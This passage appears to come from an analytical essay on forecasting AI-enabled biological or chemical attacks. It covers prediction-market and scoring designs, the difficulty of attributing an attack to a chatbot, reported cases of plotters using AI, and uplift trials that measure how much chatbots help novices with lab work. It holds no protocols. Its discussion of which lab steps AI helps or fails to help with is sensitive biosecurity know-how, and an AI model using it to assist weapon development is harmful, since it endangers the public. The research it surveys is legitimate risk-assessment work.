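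This forecast is almost impossible to score. It applied only if the world failed to act decisively, and that condition is hard to judge because the commission's progress report said the American government had taken some of the urgent actions but not enough to keep pace with the threat. It was also unclear what would count as an attack. The Arms Control Association's *WMD Commission Issues Findings* reports that Henry Sokolski, one of the commissioners, said the prediction relied on a government estimate under which a "single letter bomb that might kill one or several people" could qualify. Graham replied that the anthrax letters of 2001 killed only five people but cost billions of dollars.

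The commissioners also never explained how they arrived at "more likely than not", as a critic at the Cato Institute complained when the report came out. The same critic noted that one of them, Graham Allison, had warned in 1995 of nuclear terrorism against American targets before the decade ended, and in 2004 had called such an attack more likely than not within ten years. Both warnings were conditional on the world staying on its current path. A forecaster who attaches that condition can always credit a decade without an attack, sometimes correctly, to safeguards adopted in the meantime.

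Metaculus questions at least have deadlines and published results. In Metaculus' *Pandemic series* (2016), 81 forecasters put the chance of an attack with a genetically engineered virus by 2020 at 32%. Metaculus forecasters also gave a 29% chance of reports that a terrorist group had obtained a viable sample of a bioweapon, and a 5% chance of a bioterror attack on crops or livestock by 2020. All three questions resolved "no". If those probabilities were exactly right and the events independent, the chance of three "no" answers was 46%. Giving each event a 1% chance would have made that result 97% likely. So the three questions together are again only about two-to-one evidence that the forecasters were too worried.

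### Why betting doesn't settle it

Prediction markets work badly when the dispute is over fractions of a percent, even though a trader who knows that a price is wrong can make money by correcting it.

A hypothetical contract pays $1 if there is an attack within a year and nothing otherwise. It trades at 1.5 cents, and a trader knows that the true risk is 0.3%. She can sell the contract for 1.5 cents, but she must set aside another 98.5 cents so that the buyer gets paid if an attack happens. Her expected profit is 1.2 cents, a return of about 1.2% for the year. If a savings account pays 4%, she has no financial reason to sell and push the price down. Selling wouldn't earn more than the savings account until the price rose above 4.1 cents, almost 14 times the true risk. The price of a four-year contract worth 1.2 cents could stay above 15 cents.

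At a price of three cents, neither a trader who puts the probability at 0.3% nor one who puts it at 1.5% has a reason to trade, so the price can't show which of them is right. An exchange could partly fix this by paying interest on the money traders set aside. Fees could still take all of a 1.2-cent profit, and a market that trades in whole cents can't display 0.3%. Buyers may also doubt that an exchange would pay after a catastrophe.

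The Pentagon started building something like this but abandoned it before anyone could learn whether it worked. DARPA, its research agency, began funding research on prediction markets in 2001, as the economist Robin Hanson recounts in *The Policy Analysis Market (and FutureMAP) Archive*. The Policy Analysis Market would have let people trade on political and military events, mostly in the Middle East. On 28 July 2003, four days before a planned test, Senators Ron Wyden and Byron Dorgan held a press conference to denounce it. Wyden's press release, *Wyden Wins in Fight Against Government*, lists some of the events on the market's website: the overthrow of the King of Jordan, the assassination of Yasser Arafat and a North Korean missile attack. The senators objected that people would profit if such things happened.

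The next day, newspapers called the market "grotesque" and the Pentagon cancelled it, as Meirowitz and Tucker (2004) describe in *Learning from Terrorism Markets*. Hanson blamed "unfortunate examples" on the website, which he said some senators had spun as betting on terrorism, according to Nextgov's *DOD's misguided bet on the future* (2003). So the government cancelled the market because of how it looked and whom it might reward, not because of its accuracy. The worry about rewards had some basis, since a plotter could in principle buy contracts before an attack. Even without that problem, it would have been hard to use a market to tell a 0.3% chance from a 1.5% chance.

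### Paying forecasters without an outcome

If the outcome comes too late, one alternative is the "silver standard", which scores forecasters on how well they predict another group's median forecast. *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) proposed this method for questions that have no answer to score against.

Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 11/15* explains why this should produce honest forecasts. When forecasters can't talk to each other, the truth is the natural answer for them to converge on. If you expect the others to aim for accuracy, your best guess about their answer is the most accurate answer you can find.

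Karger and colleagues tested this on questions with checkable answers. They randomly assigned some forecasters to reciprocal scoring and others to scoring against real outcomes. The two groups were equally accurate, and both did better than a control group. This is encouraging because it means people can work just as carefully when their forecasts won't be scored against an outcome.

Reciprocal scoring also removes the luck that makes attack questions hard to score. If the other group's median is 1.5%, a forecaster who says 0.3% always receives an immediate penalty of 0.000144, the square of the difference. If forecasts were scored against outcomes, the same forecaster would score better in most years and much worse in a year with an attack. The organisers can rank forecasters by their reciprocal-scoring penalties.

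But if the other group's median is 0.3%, a forecaster who says 1.5% loses, even if 1.5% is true. A 2022 tournament on catastrophic risks shows how serious this problem could be. Bridget Williams and the Forecasting Research Institute report that the superforecasters' median probability of pathogens causing human extinction by 2100 was 0.012%. For seven specialists in biological risk it was 1.01%, more than 80 times as high. Under reciprocal scoring, superforecasters predicting each other's forecasts could get nearly perfect scores with 0.012%, and specialists predicting each other's could do the same with 1.01%, even though at least one of those numbers is badly wrong.

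Forecasters can agree for poor reasons, such as having read the same papers or started from the same past cases. In that tournament, most forecasters counted only past events that would have resolved the question, which gave them a starting rate of zero for most kinds of bioweapon attack. The scoring method also discourages forecasters from using information that the others lack, so an intelligence analyst who knows of a serious plot would score better by leaving it out of the forecast.

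*Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes* (Srinivasan, Karger and Chen, 2023) describes a market meant to deal with private information by letting forecasters see each other's forecasts. Forecasters arrive one at a time. Each sees every earlier probability, adds whatever she knows and reports a new one. After each report, the market has a small fixed chance of closing. The last forecaster's probability then takes the place of the outcome, because she has seen all the earlier forecasts and so should be the best informed.

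Everyone except the last few forecasters is paid for moving the probability towards that final figure. If the probability was q₀ before a forecaster arrived, she reports q, and the final figure is r, her payment is proportional to

r ln(q/q₀) + (1 − r) ln((1 − q)/(1 − q₀)).

Suppose she raises the probability from 0.3% to 1%, and the organisers pay $1,000 times this amount. She earns about $11 if the final figure is 1.5%, and loses about $3 if it returns to 0.3%. If the same formula were settled by whether an attack occurred, she would lose $7 in a year without one and gain about $1,200 if there was one. The self-resolving version replaces that unlikely large payout with small, prompt payments, and someone plotting an attack can't collect a prize simply because it happened.

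The last few forecasters get a flat fee because a forecaster whose report will strongly influence the final one has an incentive to exaggerate to shift it. If enough people with independent information report in between, her influence becomes negligible. Srinivasan and colleagues prove that each person then earns the most by reporting honestly, provided that everyone else does too.

The number of later forecasters needed depends on how much each one knows, and the formula gives a number that is sure to be enough. If each forecaster has a private clue that points the right way 72% of the time, about 60 are enough to keep the distortion below a tenth of a percentage point, which matters if the dispute is between 0.3% and 1.5%. If the clue points the right way only 57% of the time, the number rises to about 500. Probably few people have private clues even that good about a future biological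 attack.

The proof also requires that the clues be independent given the true answer, and that forecasters share the same starting beliefs and update them perfectly. The superforecasters and specialists in the tournament don't appear to share starting beliefs. Other patterns of behaviour are also stable, such as everyone repeating the same number, although nobody would earn anything by doing so. Srinivasan and colleagues didn't run an experiment and name empirical tests as the most important next step. They also warn in a footnote that very small probabilities may be hard to elicit when outcomes include rare extremes.

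Even if the market worked exactly as designed, the final forecaster could only combine what the participants knew. If Lugar's 85 experts had reported one after another, the last would probably have given a figure not far from the others' figures, and the market would have paid people for moving toward that last figure.

In the example, the decision-maker's choice depended on whether to give the forecasters a weight of a tenth or a fifth. The reciprocal-scoring experiment is a modest reason to use the higher weight, since it suggests that people scored this way take as much care as people scored on real events. But the researchers needed questions with answers to show that this care led to accuracy. Williams and the Forecasting Research Institute also call it an open question whether superforecasters' skill on short-run questions carries over to long-run ones.

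## What one attack would show about AI uplift

An attack would give organisers a real outcome to score their forecasters against. But it would be poor evidence about AI uplift, because measuring uplift means comparing what happens with AI to what happens without it, and investigators can see only one of the two.

Suppose a man with no scientific training talks to a chatbot for months and then poisons 200 people. Investigators would want his questions and the chatbot's answers. They might find these on his devices, unless he wiped them, or get them from the company that runs the chatbot, unless he ran a downloaded model on his own computer.

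Investigators would then have to work out whether the AI's answers helped the attacker. He may have ignored them, found that they were wrong, or got the crucial help from another person. The best evidence would be a dated record of him failing at something for weeks, getting an answer from the AI, and then succeeding. Even that would be a crude before-and-after comparison of one man, who might have been about to succeed anyway.

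Investigators would also need to know whether a search engine would have helped the attacker just as much. Even a complete transcript wouldn't show this, because he might have found the same answer as quickly in a textbook. He may not know either, and if he survives and is prosecuted, he has a reason to blame the chatbot. The company has a reason to say that it made no difference.

### What the comparison would need

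If someone has a one in 100 chance of success with a search engine and a three in 100 chance with a chatbot as well, then three of every 100 such people with chatbots succeed, and one of every 100 would have succeeded without them. As long as the chatbot never ruins an attempt that would otherwise have worked, the chance that it made the difference in any one success is

(0.03 − 0.01) / 0.03 = 2/3.

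If the chatbot sometimes misleads people, the figure could be anything from two thirds to one. Observing an attack doesn't establish the 1% or the 3%, which have to come from an experiment or a guess. Anyone who wants to attribute an attack to AI therefore still needs that kind of evidence, which the attack was supposed to improve on.

The result depends heavily on the attacker's background. The same formula gives 99% for a novice whose chance of success rises from one in 10,000 to one in 100, but only 9% for an expert whose chance rises from 20% to 22%. An attack would therefore be good evidence of uplift if investigators could be sure that the attacker couldn't have managed it alone.

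Learning that a successful attacker used a chatbot is poor evidence that chatbots help attackers. Suppose 60% of would-be attackers use one, and they are otherwise similar to those who don't. If chatbots make no difference, 60% of successful attackers will have used one. If chatbots triple the chance of success, 82% will have. One successful attacker who used a chatbot therefore favors tripling over no effect by only 1.4 to one. If 95% of would-be attackers use chatbots, the ratio falls to 1.03 to one.

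### Suspects who used AI

Reports of plotters using AI are now fairly common. *Tell me how to make a bomb*, published in October 2026 by the International Centre for Counter-Terrorism, a research institute, counts at least eleven extremist plots in Europe and North America since the start of 2025 that involved generative AI. After one arrest, in Montreal, police alleged only that a teenager had used AI "in the potential planning of an attack".

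Other descriptions infer from attackers' use of AI that it caused the harm. OECD's *AI Chatbots Used by Terrorist Groups to Plan Attacks and Manufacture Weapons* (2026), an online incident monitor entry that doesn't represent the OECD's official views, calls AI's role "pivotal" because chatbots provided information that facilitated deaths and damage. A library that provided the same information could also meet that standard.

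A Brazilian case shows how little evidence police may have. According to InternetUA's *Бразильця заарештували після того, як він розповів ChatGPT, що хоче вбити сина* (2026), a Ukrainian version of a BBC report, a 36-year-old farmer spent almost two months sending ChatGPT messages about killing his young son and other people. OpenAI alerted the FBI, which told the Brazilian authorities, and police arrested him on 19 June 2026. They found four bottles of unidentified substances in his house. OpenAI had given them his messages but not ChatGPT's replies, and it wouldn't tell the BBC why.

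So the police knew his questions but didn't know what he had learned from the chatbot. A criminal lawyer told the BBC that the full exchange could show whether the chatbot had only reacted to him or had steered the conversation. The man spent 54 days in custody, and prosecutors hadn't charged him by September. His own lawyer says he was just talking nonsense to a chatbot.

According to the same BBC report, Florida opened a criminal investigation in April 2026 into whether ChatGPT had played a part in a shooting that killed two people at Florida State University in 2025. OpenAI replied that the chatbot had supplied information that was already public. That is relevant, but it doesn't settle whether the chatbot helped, because a person may be unable to find or understand a public document, and a chatbot can explain it and answer follow-up questions.

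As of early December 2026, there appears to be no public report of a mass-casualty biological or chemical attack carried out with AI help. On the chemical side, a man in Charlotte, North Carolina, is suing OpenAI, claiming that its chatbot gave his estranged wife detailed instructions for poisoning him, according to KNST AM 790's *Man Sues OpenAI Alleging ChatGPT Helped Wife Form Plot To Poison Him* (2026). Police have investigated, but this is still an allegation and involves one intended victim.

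The closest biological cases come from Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude. In September 2026 the company said it had blocked several scientists whose research with Claude could have helped someone develop biological weapons (Volz, *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*, *The New York Times*). One wanted help with a grant application for experiments to make a virus more harmful. Anthropic could tell that the work was meant for a military research institute, but not whether anyone meant to make a weapon. Such research can also lead to vaccines. The scientists were trained and could presumably have written a grant application without help.

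Attribution is easier in computer crime, because the AI often does the work itself and leaves a log. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes criminals who copied login tokens from more than 40 organisations in about 34 hours, with AI agents doing nearly all of the work. The company tries to measure uplift in such cases as the extra harm done with AI. The log records the harm done with AI in great detail, but somebody still has to estimate what the criminals would have done without it. In a biological attack, a person would probably still do much of the practical work, so a log would record less of the attack.

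### How long investigators may take

Letters containing anthrax began to appear in the American post soon after 11 September 2001. They killed five people and sickened 17 others. The Justice Department says the investigation involved more than 10,000 interviews on six continents, 80 searches and over 5,750 grand jury subpoenas. Investigators also had to rule out an earlier suspect, whom the department's *Amerithrax Investigative Summary* (2010) covers in a separate section.

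Officials publicly identified Bruce Ivins, an Army medical researcher, as the culprit in August 2008, almost seven years after the letters. He had died the month before in an apparent suicide, and Harvard National Security Journal's *FBI Closes Amerithrax Investigation* (2010) notes that prosecutors never had the chance to charge or try him. Officials closed the case on 19 February 2010. A year later the government was still publishing replies to an outside review of the science, and the Justice Department's *Amerithrax Documents* page lists them.

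A five-year forecasting question opened in January 2001 would have closed more than two and a half years before officials named Ivins. If it had required a conviction, it could never have resolved "yes". All that work went into establishing who sent the letters. Finding out whether the attack had depended on some tool would have been harder, and the one person who might have known was already dead.

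Scientists and governments still disagree about whether the virus that causes COVID-19 came from an animal or a laboratory. This dispute isn't about an attack, but investigators of a suspicious outbreak would have to answer the same question before they could ask about an attacker, let alone a chatbot. In June 2025 a panel of 27 experts concluded that the evidence leaned towards an animal origin. The WHO (2025), which had convened the panel, said that all hypotheses must remain under consideration because China had not shared early genetic sequences or details of work at laboratories in Wuhan. Other governments had intelligence reports that neither the WHO nor the panel had seen, according to CIDRAP's *WHO adds XFG to SARS-CoV-2 variants under monitoring*.

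The White House's *Lab Leak* (2025) presents a laboratory leak as the true origin of COVID-19. Carlson's *Animal spillover?* (2026) reported that the argument intensified again in July 2026 after the release of Anthony Fauci's pandemic diaries. The RAND Forecasting Initiative sensibly excludes any finding about COVID-19 from its question on engineered disease. But its team says it will rely on broad scientific consensus as well as official declarations, so if an outbreak occurred in 2029, the team could still be waiting for that consensus well into the 2030s.

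### Attacks that don't happen

A forecast can also prevent the event it is about. Suppose the annual risk of attack is 1.5%, a safeguard would prevent 70% of attacks, and a decision-maker who fully trusts the forecasters will adopt it only if they publish a figure above 0.71%. Any single figure they publish will then be wrong, even if they anticipate her response. A figure above 0.71% leads her to adopt the safeguard, which cuts the risk to 0.45%, and a lower figure leaves the risk at 1.5%.

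The more useful forecaster then gets the worse score. With the safeguard in place, and leaving out the part of the Brier penalty that chance makes unavoidable, someone who said 1.5% has an average penalty of (0.015 − 0.0045)², or about 0.00011. A colleague who said 0.3%, and would have persuaded the decision-maker not to use the safeguard, has a penalty of (0.003 − 0.0045)². The first penalty is 49 times the second.

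The obvious fix is to ask forecasters for two probabilities, one with the safeguard and one without. Their answers, say 0.45% and 1.5%, could both be right, but only the forecast for the option chosen can be scored. If the 1.5% forecast persuades the decision-maker to adopt the safeguard, that forecast can't be scored.

It is also hard to tell afterwards whether someone has prevented an attack. OECD's *ChatGPT Alerts Authorities to Suspected Child Harm Plot in Brazil* (2026) credits OpenAI's alert with preventing potential harm, but police were still trying to establish whether the farmer had taken any concrete step. Anthropic banned the accounts of the scientists it had blocked. That was probably the right decision, but it means the company may never find out what they would have done with its help.

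An attack also doesn't show how many other attempts failed. The number of attacks depends on how many people try and on each attempt's chance of success, and uplift concerns only the chance of success. One attack could follow 100 attempts at a 1% chance each, or 33 at a 3% chance. Unless somebody counts the failures, nobody can tell, even after several attacks, whether AI tripled the chance of success or three times as many people tried.

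People who try and fail to carry out a biological or chemical attack have good reason to keep quiet. Researchers learned of some former interest in mass-casualty weapons within Boko Haram, the Nigerian jihadist group, only by interviewing people who had left it. The Decoder's *Terrorist groups are using every major AI chatbot for attack planning* quotes their study's conclusion that the group's use of AI "remains conventional". Other groups may have considered such weapons, or tried and failed, without anyone interviewing their members.

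### What only an attack can test

Attack-resolved questions have one advantage over any trial because they cover everything an attacker must do. An attacker has to want to carry out the attack, obtain what they need without alarming anyone, do the work, and avoid arrest until it is done. The volunteers in an uplift trial do only part of the work, and they have permission to do it.

AI might help with some of those steps and hinder others. Suppose a chatbot triples a plotter's chance of managing the technical work, from 1% to 3%, but the company that runs it spots half of the plotters who use it and reports them in time. The overall chance is then 1.5%. A trial would show a gain of two percentage points, when the true gain is half a point. Such detection is plausible, given that the Brazilian farmer came to the attention of the police because he had confided in a chatbot.

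An attack is therefore good evidence about the total danger. In the worked example, one attack favours the high-risk world by five to one, regardless of who carried it out or how they learned to do it. That is enough for some decisions. An official deciding about DNA screening can largely ignore AI's part in the last attack, because screening can also stop attackers who didn't use a chatbot. A company deciding whether to restrict its model has to consider AI's part, because the restriction prevents only attacks that depend on the model.

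### How to word AI's part in an attack

Question writers can require that AI caused an attack, require only that the attacker used it, or leave AI out. Questions with these three wordings would resolve differently in these hypothetical cases.

| What happened | "AI caused the attack" | "The attacker used AI" | AI not mentioned |
|---|---|---|---|
| A novice got past repeated failures with a chatbot's advice | Yes, after a long dispute | Yes | Yes |
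| An attacker used a chatbot only to plan a train journey | No | Yes | Yes |
| An attacker relied on a chatbot but wiped every device | Probably "no", wrongly | Probably "no", wrongly | Yes |
| An expert used no AI | No | No | Yes |

The only real merit of the "caused" wording is that it is closest to uplift. A forecaster has to multiply the chance of an attack, the chance that AI made the difference, and the chance that somebody proves it before the deadline. If those are 2%, 50% and 20%, the forecast should be 0.2%. The risk of an AI-caused attack is 1%, so a company that takes the forecast as that risk will underestimate it by a factor of five. Softer phrases such as "materially enabled", which one of the Manifold questions uses, have the same problem to a lesser degree.

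Investigators can settle the "used" wording sooner, sometimes within days of obtaining the attacker's phone. But it counts even an attacker who used a chatbot only to plan a train journey, and it becomes less informative every year as chatbots spread. Once nearly everyone uses one, a "yes" will show little more than that an attack happened.

A forecasting question that leaves AI out can be settled most quickly and reliably, although officials may still need years to decide whether an outbreak was deliberate. The forecast is also the easiest to use, because it supplies the p in the rule for adopting a safeguard. It doesn't show how much of that risk comes from AI, but a company can get that information elsewhere.

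If 60% of would-be attackers use chatbots, as before, and chatbots triple their chance of success, there are 2.2 attacks for every one that would happen without chatbots, so about 55% of attacks depend on them. The decision-maker's estimate for all attacks is 0.54% a year, and taking away all AI help would lower it to about 0.25%. Both inputs will be rough, because the tripling has to come from uplift trials and the 60% from surveys or police records. Restrictions on AI could reduce the risk by at most about 55%, and one company restricting one model will achieve less, perhaps much less, because an attacker can switch to another.

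## How well earlier tests stand in for an attack

The estimate that about 55% of attacks would depend on chatbots used an invented figure, a tripling of each attacker's chance of success. A real figure has to come from tests and trials. These range from ones that take days and involve no laboratory work to ones that take months and more closely resemble what an attacker would have to do, though never very closely.

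### Exams for AI models

The Virology Capabilities Test is an exam on troubleshooting virology experiments. Each question comes with a list of statements, and test-takers must select all the true ones and no false ones to get it right. In early 2025 OpenAI's o3 model outscored 94% of virologists on questions from their own specialties, according to METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models.

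Companies used to use exams like this to help rule out risk, because a model that knows less than the experts probably can't do much for a novice. METR points out that this no longer works, because models now beat experts on most biology exams. A high score doesn't show whether a novice could use what the model knows. And if everyone expects the next model to outscore the virologists, a forecasting question about whether it will is almost useless for making decisions.

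Newer tests go beyond exam questions, but most are still run entirely on computers. *BenchBench-Cloning* (2026) tests models on planning how to join pieces of DNA and checks the plans in a simulator. Each model gives one response to one request, although scientists usually go back and forth with a model. The simulator can't reproduce every variation in materials and handling, and according to the paper, the test doesn't measure whether models improve laboratory results.

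A computer test can also underestimate a model's ability. In *ABC-Bench* (2026), a model wrote instructions for a laboratory robot, and all three real runs produced the right DNA, although the model had done less well in simulation. The researchers suspect that it hadn't always checked its own work in simulation, whereas in the real runs they kept showing it the error messages until the instructions ran. Three runs is a very small sample, but the result suggests that a simulated score shouldn't be treated as an upper limit.

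### Novices with AI at a computer

None of these tests measures uplift, because they don't compare people with AI to people without it. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) made that comparison. (An LLM, or large language model, is the kind of AI behind chatbots, and "in silico" means on a computer.) Ten people from fields such as English and philosophy answered written and multiple-choice questions, sometimes with AI and sometimes with only the internet. Another 47, who had scientific or technical backgrounds and could program, did longer tasks, usually one each, with time limits of up to 13 hours.

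Novices with AI were about three and a half times as accurate as novices without it, at over 17% compared with about 5%. The paper's headline is that they were 4.16 times as accurate, with a 95% interval of 2.63 to 6.87, but these figures are odds ratios. Odds are the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong, so 5% accuracy means odds of 1 to 19. Multiplying those odds by 4.16 gives an accuracy of about 18%, which roughly matches the paper's figure for novices with AI. From the same 5% starting point, the interval corresponds to accuracies from about 12% to 27%.

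On the Virology Capabilities Test, the novices' average score rose from 0.051 without AI to 0.277 with it. The experts, who also had the internet but no AI, averaged 0.222, though they had only 15 to 30 minutes for each question. Novices with AI beat the experts on three of the four tests that had expert scores.

One reason for caution is that only ten people took the written tests, which is very few however many questions they answered. Some participants had experience of testing AI models, and everyone knew when they had AI. Even with AI, most answers were wrong, and the novices often didn't realise. When they said they were 100% confident, they scored only about 0.45 on average. Confident mistakes are more serious in a laboratory, where one can waste a week of work, than in an exam, where it loses a single mark.

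AI gave no advantage on one of the eight tests, a long virology design task. The average score was 0.534 with AI and 0.582 without. Zhang and colleagues think this is because every participant received the published paper that described the method and only had to interpret it. If so, AI may help much less when people already have a good source.

### Written plans that experts grade

Some trials ask people to write a plan for an attack, which experts then grade. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (Peppin, Reuel and colleagues, 2024) reviews the early ones. In one 2023 exercise, a few small groups of students without scientific training used chatbots to plan an attack, and the researchers concluded that AI would make dangerous pathogens widely accessible. But no group worked without AI, so the exercise couldn't show uplift.

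Later trials added a comparison group that used only the internet. RAND tested 45 people, and OpenAI tested GPT-4 with 50 biologists with PhDs and 50 undergraduates. Neither found a statistically significant difference. Anthropic reported "minor uplift" from Claude 3 but didn't publish the sample size or say whether the result was significant.

These models are now very old. Zhang and colleagues report that in Anthropic's later trials, Claude 3.7 and Claude 4 gave novices notable uplift in planning how to acquire a bioweapon. In 2026, Anthropic reported that PhD-level biologists wrote considerably better plans with its newer AI than with the internet alone, although graders judged none of the plans fully workable.

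Nobody carries out these plans, so the graders' scores are opinions that nobody can check. A grader can spot a missing step or a false claim, but it is much harder to judge whether a novice could follow the plan or how quickly the novice would notice and fix a mistake. Graders fail a plan that contains a serious error, but a real attacker might find the error on the second attempt.

### A pilot with ten people

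*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* reports a trial with ten employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory who had never worked in a biology laboratory. Five had ChatGPT o1 and the internet, and five had only the internet. The task was to get harmless bacteria to produce a protein. It took three days, and each participant could try it twice.

| Result | With AI | Internet only |
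|---|---|---|
| Finished at the first attempt | 3 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| Finished within two attempts | 4 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| Laboratory confirmed the protein | 3 of 5 | 2 of 5 |

The threefold difference in the first row could be due to chance. If AI made no difference and four of the ten participants finished, at least three of those four would be in the AI group about a quarter of the time. By the end, the groups differed by one person. Experts also helped participants who got stuck, which probably hid some of any difference between the groups.

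The pilot was more useful for showing how AI help can go wrong. In early sessions, volunteers used a version of ChatGPT with vision and voice, and its instructions often included pressing a red button that the equipment didn't have. The Los Alamos team concluded that trials like this should concentrate on where and how AI helps rather than on a single test of statistical significance. That focus is reasonable, but someone deciding about safeguards also needs to know how much AI helps, and a trial with ten people is too small to show that.

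### The Active Site trial

The best evidence comes from a much larger trial by Active Site, a research non-profit, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). Active Site recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and randomly assigned 77 to use AI and the internet and 76 to use only the internet. Participants spent up to eight weeks on five tasks, working in four-hour sessions on weekdays.

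The AI group could use the leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google as of mid-2025, without the extra filters that block dangerous requests. Everyone had a fully equipped laboratory and safety training, but no protocols or teaching. Participants had to work out which materials they needed from a list that included irrelevant ones. All the materials were low-risk, and the virus participants tried to produce was harmless. The scientists who judged the samples didn't know which group had made them.

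Three of the tasks formed the core sequence, which models the main steps in making a virus from its genetic code. Before the trial began, the researchers named completion of all three as their main measure.

| Task | With AI | Internet only | Ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measuring small volumes of liquid | 82% | 78% | 1.05 (0.89 to 1.25) |
| Growing human cells (core) | 69% | 55% | 1.25 (0.97 to 1.62) |
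| Assembling DNA (core) | 16% | 18% | 0.85 (0.42 to 1.69) |
| Producing a harmless virus (core) | 18% | 12% | 1.54 (0.72 to 3.29) |
| Measuring RNA | 10% | 7% | 1.58 (0.57 to 4.43) |
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% | 0.79 (0.24 to 2.62) |

Only four people with AI and five without it completed all three core tasks. Every interval in the table includes 1, the value for no effect. The AI group did better on four of the five tasks. The strongest sign of a benefit was in growing cells, where the AI group also succeeded about six days sooner on average. Among people who attended at least 35 of the 39 sessions, 80% of the AI group and 63% of the internet group managed this task, a statistically significant difference. But the researchers made many comparisons without adjusting for the number, so one significant result isn't very surprising.

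### What nine successes can show

The result for the core tasks depends on very few people. If two more members of the AI group had finished them, the ratio would have been 1.18 instead of 0.79, and the main finding would have been that AI helped slightly.

We can calculate how much can be learned from the nine successes. If the groups are the same size and AI makes no difference, each person who finishes is equally likely to come from either group. If AI instead doubles the chance of finishing, each is twice as likely to come from the AI group as from the other. The table gives the chance that exactly four of nine finishers would come from the AI group.

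| True effect of AI on the chance of finishing | Chance of a four–five split |
|---|---|
| None | 25% |
| Doubles it | 10% |
| Triples it | 4% |
| Multiplies it by five | 0.8% |

The result therefore favours no effect over a fivefold increase by more than 30 to one and over a tripling by about six to one, but over a doubling by only 2.4 to one. Someone who had thought a doubling and no effect equally likely should still give the doubling an almost 30% chance.

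If AI doubled attackers' chance of success, half of the successful attacks by people who used it would have failed without it. So the trial is fairly good evidence against a huge effect on novices, but weak evidence against a smaller effect, such as a doubling, that would still justify a safeguard.

The researchers hadn't planned for so few successes. They designed the trial to detect a rise in the success rate from 18.8% to 40.4%, and specialists and superforecasters had predicted in a survey that the rate would be 12% without AI and 27% with it. Hong and colleagues calculate that, at the internet group's actual success rate, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling.

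The researchers also combined all five tasks in a statistical model that allowed for differences in task difficulty and in people's ability. They estimated that AI multiplies the chance of success on a typical task of this kind by 1.42 (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62), with an 86% probability that it helps at all. They turned to this analysis after the main results proved inconclusive, so it deserves less weight than the measure they had chosen beforehand.

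Several of the trial's figures are easy to confuse. The 1.42 is for one typical task, while the model's estimate for completing the core sequence is 1.32, with an interval of 0.69 to 2.35. By coincidence, the upper limit of 2.62 appears both in this model and in the plain comparison of four successes with five. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* reports that the AI group did better at 16 of 17 steps, while the paper reports 21 of 22. In both, the exception is the last step of assembling DNA.

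The step-by-step results suggest that AI helped people start and get further, even if it didn't help them finish. That could matter a great deal to an attacker who has more than eight weeks.

### Why the gains at a computer didn't appear at the bench

*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, calls the evidence on laboratory uplift mixed. AI helped novices a lot in the computer-based trial but little in the laboratory trial. Outdated models can't explain the difference, because both trials used models of the same generation, including o3, Gemini 2.5 and Claude Opus 4. Both also compared novices with AI to novices with the internet.

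Chance alone probably can't explain this result. In the computer-based trial, AI made accurate answers three and a half times as likely. If it had made people more likely to finish the core tasks by the same factor, the probability of a four–five split would have been about 2.5%. With such small numbers, the trial could easily have missed a modest benefit, but probably not one that large.

The obvious explanation is that novices lack hands-on skill, which a chatbot can't give them by describing how healthy cells look. Both groups in the Active Site trial named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model, which makes sense if they needed to watch someone do the work.

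But 55% of the internet group grew cells without AI or a teacher, even though the task was supposed to depend heavily on hands-on skill. *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, a 2026 essay by Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak from the biosecurity group SecureBio, argues that biosecurity professionals risk relying too much on laboratory inexperience for protection. It says the simplest route to misuse needs only basic laboratory skills.

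The chatbots' advice was also often wrong. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans reviewed the participants' chat transcripts and laboratory notebooks for their reanalysis, *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (SecureBio and RAND, November 2026). They looked at the DNA task, in which participants had to choose the right pieces of DNA from a list before doing any laboratory work. The original data suggested that 56 people in the AI group had chosen correctly but only 12 of them then succeeded, which made a lack of hands-on skill look like the main obstacle.

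Many of the 56 had asked for several pieces, only some of them right, and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 people used both the right pieces and a method that could work. The 12 successes are 41% of those 29, compared with 21% of the 56. Rodriguez and colleagues admit that the others might have failed at the bench anyway, and the 29 may also have been more capable or more careful than the rest. Still, choosing the pieces is done entirely on a computer, where one would expect a chatbot to be useful, and almost half of those who asked for materials ended up with the wrong ones.

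The users may be partly to blame. In the computer-based trial, AI models working alone often outscored novices who were using AI, so the novices weren't getting all the help the models could give. In the Active Site trial, 40% of the AI group never uploaded a picture, although a photograph of a failed experiment might have helped a model to diagnose the problem. However, people who used AI more weren't significantly more likely to succeed at growing cells. That is only weak evidence that more use doesn't help, because people who are struggling may ask more questions.

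The questions may explain part of the gap. Expert virologists with internet access scored only 0.222 on the Virology Capabilities Test, so its questions must be hard to answer using the internet. By contrast, textbooks, suppliers' instructions and videos cover standard laboratory procedures, so a person in the internet group could find a decent guide to growing cells. Similarly, everyone in the long virology task had the published paper.

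Better models can fix wrong advice, and people can learn to use the models well with practice. Rodriguez and colleagues report that models from 2026 no longer make several of the mistakes that misled participants, and handle badly written questions better. They expect that trials with newer models could find greater uplift. That is plausible, and a good reason not to treat the Active Site result as a description of AI at the end of 2026. But better advice about DNA is only a proxy for success in the lab, and the Active Site trial showed how misleading such a proxy can be.

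### What a perfect laboratory trial would miss

Even if Active Site repeated its trial with thousands of people and the newest models, and measured the effect exactly, the result would leave out intent, acquiring materials, avoiding the police and releasing the agent. It would also leave out some of the technical work, because Active Site's volunteers started with a stocked laboratory and did the core tasks as separate exercises rather than as one project.

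Peppin and colleagues said in 2024 that they knew of no empirical study linking access to information through AI with the later steps of an attack. A trial can't include an actual release, and volunteers who know they are in a trial can't show whether AI would make someone more willing to attack.

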